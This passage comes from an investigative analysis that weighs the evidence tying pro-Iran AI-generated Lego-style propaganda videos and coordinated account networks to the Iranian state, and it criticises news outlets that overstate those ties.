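The report's conclusions also use the stronger wording. RRM Canada ranks the videos above the activity of "Russia or any other state actors", as though the group were itself part of the state. The unit could have reported a large foreign propaganda campaign and left open who was behind it, because the definition of foreign information manipulation that Global Affairs Canada uses covers efforts by "state or non-state actors".

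### What a tie to a politician's media team implies

Someone Jalili's campaign trusted is closer to power than a similar campaign worker in France would be, but that closeness does not show that they take orders from the state. If a student made videos for a losing French presidential candidate and started a satirical YouTube channel with friends a year later, few people would call the channel linked to the French state, even if the candidate also sat in the Senate. The tie means more in Iran because the authorities vet everyone who runs for president and Jalili owes his council seat to the supreme leader.

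The link is also not very surprising, because Jalili is popular with young hardliners, and the people behind Explosive Media describe themselves as young admirers of the late supreme leader who know how to make videos. In a group of eight or nine such people in Tehran, one could easily have helped with his campaign. RRM Canada looked at a channel with several hosts and reports a political past for one of them. It introduces its evidence as "some examples", so it may have found more, but it doesn't say that any other host or maker has worked for Jalili.

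The link fits some of the group's statements about itself. It told The New Yorker that the team had "a background in social activism", which could be a euphemism for campaign work. Its denial to McNeil of any connection to the government might also be narrower than it sounded. Iranians often use the word for government, *dowlat*, to mean the president's administration and not the whole state, and since 2024 the president has been Jalili's opponent, Pezeshkian. A former Jalili volunteer could honestly deny a connection to that administration. The sales would still cast doubt on the denial, unless the buyer was an institution outside the president's control.

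If the Telegram account was Jalili's and the referral happened, the link is amplification by a politician who also holds state office. The report contains no evidence that he or his staff paid for a video or chose its target, though they may have done so. A team that lost an election might well want to keep its best presenter working and its audience engaged until the next one, and a new channel with no politician's name on it would be a sensible way to do that. The known facts fit this explanation about as well as they fit a former campaign worker joining his friends.

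An order from the government would normally come from a ministry that answers to Pezeshkian, and one from the IRGC would come through its commanders or media outlets. Jalili is in charge of neither. He could still use his influence to help the makers, for example by asking whoever handed out internet access to give it to them, or by introducing them to a buyer. RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes* raised doubt about whether the makers take orders from Tehran, and the Canadian evidence doesn't resolve it.

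The Canadian finding also doesn't support The Jerusalem Post's label "IRGC-linked", since RRM Canada doesn't mention the IRGC. Jalili fought in the Iran-Iraq war as a member of the Basij, the IRGC's volunteer militia, but his service in the 1980s isn't evidence about who runs a Telegram channel now.

Reasoning by association can produce many links like this, because Iran's political class is so small and intermarried that almost any loyal activist is two or three introductions away from somebody important. For example, Jalili's brother Vahid is a senior official at the state broadcaster, so one more step would connect Individual 1 to state television, a possible buyer of the group's videos. There is no evidence that Vahid Jalili has had anything to do with the group.

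### Corroboration and rebuttal

No newsroom, research group or other government is known to have independently confirmed the Jalili link, and the finding has received little attention. Gooya News repeated it on 2 December in an article about the CGTN interview, describing the link as probable, which is more cautious than the Canadian summary. But Gooya News relayed the ministry's conclusion without checking the posts, so it doesn't count as a second source.

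The unit's earlier work on the hacking group Handala is a useful comparison. RRM Canada's *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots* described an operation in July 2025 against five journalists at Iran International, one of them from Canada, and included a section on links to Iranian intelligence. The G7 mechanism issued a joint statement on Iranian repression abroad that September, and Global Affairs Canada lists the Handala report as background to it. The list that Global Affairs Canada had online in late August included no such statement about Explosive Media. That is only weak evidence of doubt among Canada's allies, because the list doesn't include Canada's own report on the group either, and because governments have more reason to act together against hackers who expose journalists than against people who make insulting cartoons.

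The group denies in general terms that the government runs it, but it doesn't seem to have publicly addressed Individual 1, his work for Jalili or the referral. Its silence means little if nobody has asked it about them. When CGTN interviewed "Mr Explosive" in November, the Canadian report had been online for at least four months, but Gooya News's summary of the interview includes no question about Jalili.

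## Other makers of similar videos, in Iran and abroad

RRM Canada's finding concerns one presenter in one Tehran group, but McNeil wrote about pro-Iran "groups" in the plural. By July, people in at least four countries were making similar videos, including a former nurse in the United States, a Pakistani news outlet and Greek campaigners against an American base. A state-run institute, Revayat-e Fath, has apparently made at least one too. Evidence about Explosive Media doesn't apply to any of these makers. The argument about internet access, for example, applies only to people who upload from inside Iran, because people elsewhere don't need Tehran's permission to post.

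### PersiaBoi and the nurse from Milwaukee

In April, Al Jazeera mentioned two more Iranian accounts that made Lego-style videos, PersiaBoi and Southern Punk. The person behind PersiaBoi turned out to live in the United States. On 18 July the New York Post reported on a nurse, formerly in Milwaukee, who makes pro-Iran Lego videos. The Israeli news site mako repeated the story the next day and identified the account as PersiaBoi. According to mako, he presents himself as an Iranian-American and a "Lego journalist" who covers the information war "brick by brick", and has nearly 160,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok.

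Israeli headlines about him overstated his role. mako's translates as "The former nurse behind the Iranian Lego propaganda videos", although its article describes him as only one of the makers. NEWSru.co.il's Russian headline, *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026), means "Author of Iranian Lego-style propaganda videos turns out to be a nurse from the US". The web address of the Post's own article uses a milder verb, "fuels". Someone who read only the Israeli headlines would think that one man in America had made all the videos, including Explosive Media's, and that the dispute over Tehran's role was settled.

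In April the nurse openly told RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that he made such videos. He said that the Islamic Republic and its supporters were using the animations to mock Trump, praised Iran's social media strategy as "brilliant", and claimed that Netanyahu and a "synagogue of Satan" were controlling Trump. He didn't say whether he considered himself part of the Islamic Republic's effort or one of its supporters. The second seems more likely, since mako reported that he had a hospital job until last year.

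NEWSru.co.il's summary of the Post's story contains no claim that Tehran pays or directs him, or that he works with Explosive Media. If the Post had found either, it would surely have led with it, because an American resident paid by the Iranian government is a much bigger story than a nurse who makes videos as a hobby. The only known tie is that the Iranian embassy in South Africa amplified one of his videos by calling it a "masterpiece".

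His videos do overlap oddly with Explosive Media's. In July both accounts published videos celebrating the death of the American senator Lindsey Graham. The Jerusalem Post watched one of these on Explosive Media's Telegram channel. In it, a medic ticks "Lindsey" off a list, and the next name is "Laura". The Post also credits the group with a second video, "Bullseye Loomer", but its only source for this is Laura Loomer, the activist the video targets. mako credits PersiaBoi with a video that puts a sniper's crosshairs on Loomer's head, and with a Graham video that has a song in which the senator is called first on the list.

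These may be the same two videos, shared by both accounts, or four separate ones. Two makers could easily have thought of the crosshairs independently, since mako reports that people at Ali Khamenei's funeral had carried signs showing Loomer's face in a gunsight. The list is less likely to be a coincidence, though one maker may have copied it from the other. If they exchanged videos, that would be their first known contact. Comparing the files and upload times should settle the question. The answer matters to Loomer, who told the Post that she had increased her security, because a threat made in the United States calls for a different response from one made in Tehran.

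### Southern Punk, Nukta and the copycats

Nobody seems to have published anything about who runs Southern Punk, or any evidence tying it to the state. Even its location is uncertain, since PersiaBoi also passed for an Iranian account in April. If Southern Punk was uploading from inside Iran during the blackout, it would probably have needed permission to go online, as Alimardani argues about Explosive Media. The X feature that exposed holders of white SIMs last year might show where the account is based.

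Nukta is much easier to investigate because it is an ordinary Pakistani news outlet whose presenters use their names. One of them, Amber Shamsi, used to report for the BBC World Service and helped launch a fact-checking platform with UN support, according to Nukta's website. Another, Kamran Khan, hosts a political commentary programme there. Nukta made its own Lego-style video shortly before Iran and the United States met for talks in Islamabad on 11 April. Pakistan hosted the talks, so a Pakistani outlet had its own reasons to make one that week. Nukta's page for an episode about the ceasefire is titled "How Pakistan saved the world".

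No known report alleges that Iran had anything to do with Nukta's video. Having well-known presenters doesn't rule out Iranian involvement, because an outlet's owners have more say in such things than the people on screen. But without evidence of it, there is no more reason to suspect Nukta than any other newsroom that copied a popular format.

RRM Canada mentions the remaining makers only once, saying that it has found "a growing number of copycat creators". It doesn't say who or where they are, how many it found or whether any of them has a tie to a state. But the report's opening sentence is broad enough to include them, since it links "the ongoing viral information operation using AI Lego-style figures" to Iran without naming a maker. It is also unclear whether the audience figures include copycats. The text refers to people who saw "an AI Lego-style video", while the label on the graph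 refers to Explosive News's videos. The label is probably right, but if the analysts included copycats, some of the 83 million views were of videos made by people with no known link to Tehran.

Some of the makers whom Iranian embassies promote don't use Lego figures. On 16 April the embassy in Bulgaria shared a video in which Netanyahu holds the Epstein files and makes Trump dance. EBU Spotlight recognised the logo of Mujtaba Arts, a self-described "AI visual artist" with several similar videos. It also ran a video by TheForbiddenClothes, the merchandise seller, through Google's SynthID detector and found hidden watermarks throughout. The watermarks show that at least part of the video was made with Google's AI tools, but not who used them or from where.

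### Studies of the accounts that spread the material

The largest numbers in coverage of pro-Iran memes come from studies of coordinated accounts. These studies mostly concern distributors, who may never have made a video. The Israeli company Cyabra did two studies, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) did one, of two networks it named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War.

| Study | Period (2026) | Accounts | Views | Main content |
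|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyabra, first study | 28 February–7 March | Tens of thousands of fake accounts, plus real ones | 145 million on four platforms | Faked footage of Iranian strikes and weapons |
| Cyabra, second study | Up to 23 March | 47 fake accounts | 40 million | Faked American military funerals, soldiers in distress, grieving children |
| ISD, BRICS4CLICKS | 28 February–27 March | 23 | 772 million on X | War news, false claims, AI videos |
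| ISD, Verified4War | 28 February–27 March | 18 | 370 million on X | War rumours, clickbait questions |

Neither Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), the first study, nor its *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, which covers both, mentions Lego. Most of the material was fake footage meant to pass as real, such as a burning Burj Khalifa or a row of coffins under American flags, whereas a Lego-style Trump is obviously not real. A team that makes satire under its own name and an anonymous account that posts fake footage of coffins may both want Iran to win, but that is no reason to think the same people run them.

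Cyabra uses "coordinated" to mean that many accounts posted the same videos with nearly identical captions, used the same hashtags and posted in bursts. For example, it counted 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC on 5 March. The study's 37,000 posts average fewer than 200 an hour, so this was a real spike. But people who copy a popular video often copy its caption too, and posting jumps after big news. A case from the second study is more convincing evidence of coordination. One account published seven videos, apparently made from the same AI prompt, within one minute, and fake accounts then filled the comments to push the videos up the rankings.

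Cyabra's evidence that Iran was behind the campaign is weaker than its evidence of coordination. Cyabra points out that the accounts portrayed Iran as winning and used the hashtag #israelterroriststate, as accounts in an earlier campaign had done after Iran attacked Israel in April 2024. Any supporter of Iran might do both. Cyabra also says that one of the leading TikTok accounts, which claims to be in Los Angeles, is in Iran, but it doesn't explain how it worked this out. If Cyabra is right, the account was posting from Iran in the first week of the blackout, so whoever ran it probably had official permission to be online.

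Fake accounts may also have reached only a small part of the audience. Cyabra credits their content with 18 million "potential views", about an eighth of the 145 million. Cyabra doesn't explain how potential views differ from views, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests most people saw the material through real accounts.

For ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), analysts began with accounts that X's algorithm recommended to them, recorded each account's location, name changes and verification date, and then mapped which accounts reposted which. Other accounts in the same network were the source of 82 per cent of reposts in BRICS4CLICKS and 91 per cent in Verified4War. Most BRICS4CLICKS accounts had changed their usernames since the war began, often to pass as news outlets from countries such as Russia or China. Times of Iran News, the most popular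 account in Verified4War, had changed its name 69 times since 2021.

This is good evidence that the accounts in each network were working together, but it doesn't show for whom. X's data placed the BRICS4CLICKS accounts in West Asian countries such as Iraq and Lebanon, and 14 of the 18 Verified4War accounts in South or Southeast Asia, though ISD warns that VPNs can distort such data. ISD says it has no further evidence that either network is state-backed, and that it can't tell whether the people behind them want money or believe in the cause. Embassies and Russian officials shared some of the posts, but Iranian embassies also share a German comedian's videos. Verified4War accounts posted questions like "do you stand with Iran" to attract replies, a tactic that would suit a business that makes money from clicks at least as well as an intelligence service.

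Lego videos appear only once in ISD's article, as material that Verified4War accounts shared after Iranian state media had made it popular. Other posts drew much of the networks' audience. The most viewed BRICS4CLICKS post named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and the most viewed Verified4War post spread a rumour that Netanyahu was dead.

Others repeated ISD's figure without its caution. RRM Canada credits a billion views to Iran's AI operations, including Minecraft and Pixar-style videos, and its only source is ISD's study. But the study mentions neither Minecraft nor Pixar, doesn't attribute the networks to Iran, and counts views of all the accounts' pro-Iran posts, whether or not they were made with AI. ISD added to the confusion two days after the study with *Iran takes new approach to war propaganda* (2026), a short notice about its coverage in The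 Economist. The notice opens with the Iranian regime's new approach to propaganda, then gives the billion views as part of the evidence that the approach is working.

Another study, *From Texas to Tehran*, describes at least 61 accounts as IRGC-affiliated, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some pretended to be in the British Isles and others in the Americas. Investigators had already linked them to campaigns aimed at Britain, including one about Scottish independence, and the accounts switched to defending Iran when the war began. That history makes state control more plausible, because an ordinary admirer of Iran has little reason to pose as a Briton and post about Scottish independence. But even if the IRGC runs these accounts, it may not have made the videos they share.

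### Labels without evidence

The Jerusalem Post was less careful in July, when it called Explosive Media "IRGC-linked". Two things in its article might support the label. One is the "customer" remark, which the paper translates as "client" and which, as quoted, doesn't mention the IRGC. The other is Loomer's statement that the IRGC produces the videos, for which the article mentions no evidence. The paper may have had better grounds that it didn't print.

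On 29 July, Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site for Orthodox Jewish readers, posted a Lego rap video that shows Trump as Netanyahu's puppet. The headline credits the video to Iran, and the line below it says the Revolutionary Guards (IRGC) had published the video in recent days. The item has almost no other text and cites no source or account. Explosive Media, PersiaBoi or a copycat could have made the video. If an IRGC account did post it, "published" would be accurate, but readers would still think the IRGC had made it.

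RTÉ made a similar mistake about a video with no Lego in it. It described a clip of Trump at a keyboard, singing about a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, as part of a wave of content "apparently produced in Iran". The song is almost certainly the one that EBU Spotlight traced to Snicklink, the comedian in Germany. RTÉ knew that Iran's embassy in South Africa had shared the clip, and probably assumed for that reason that it came from Iran.
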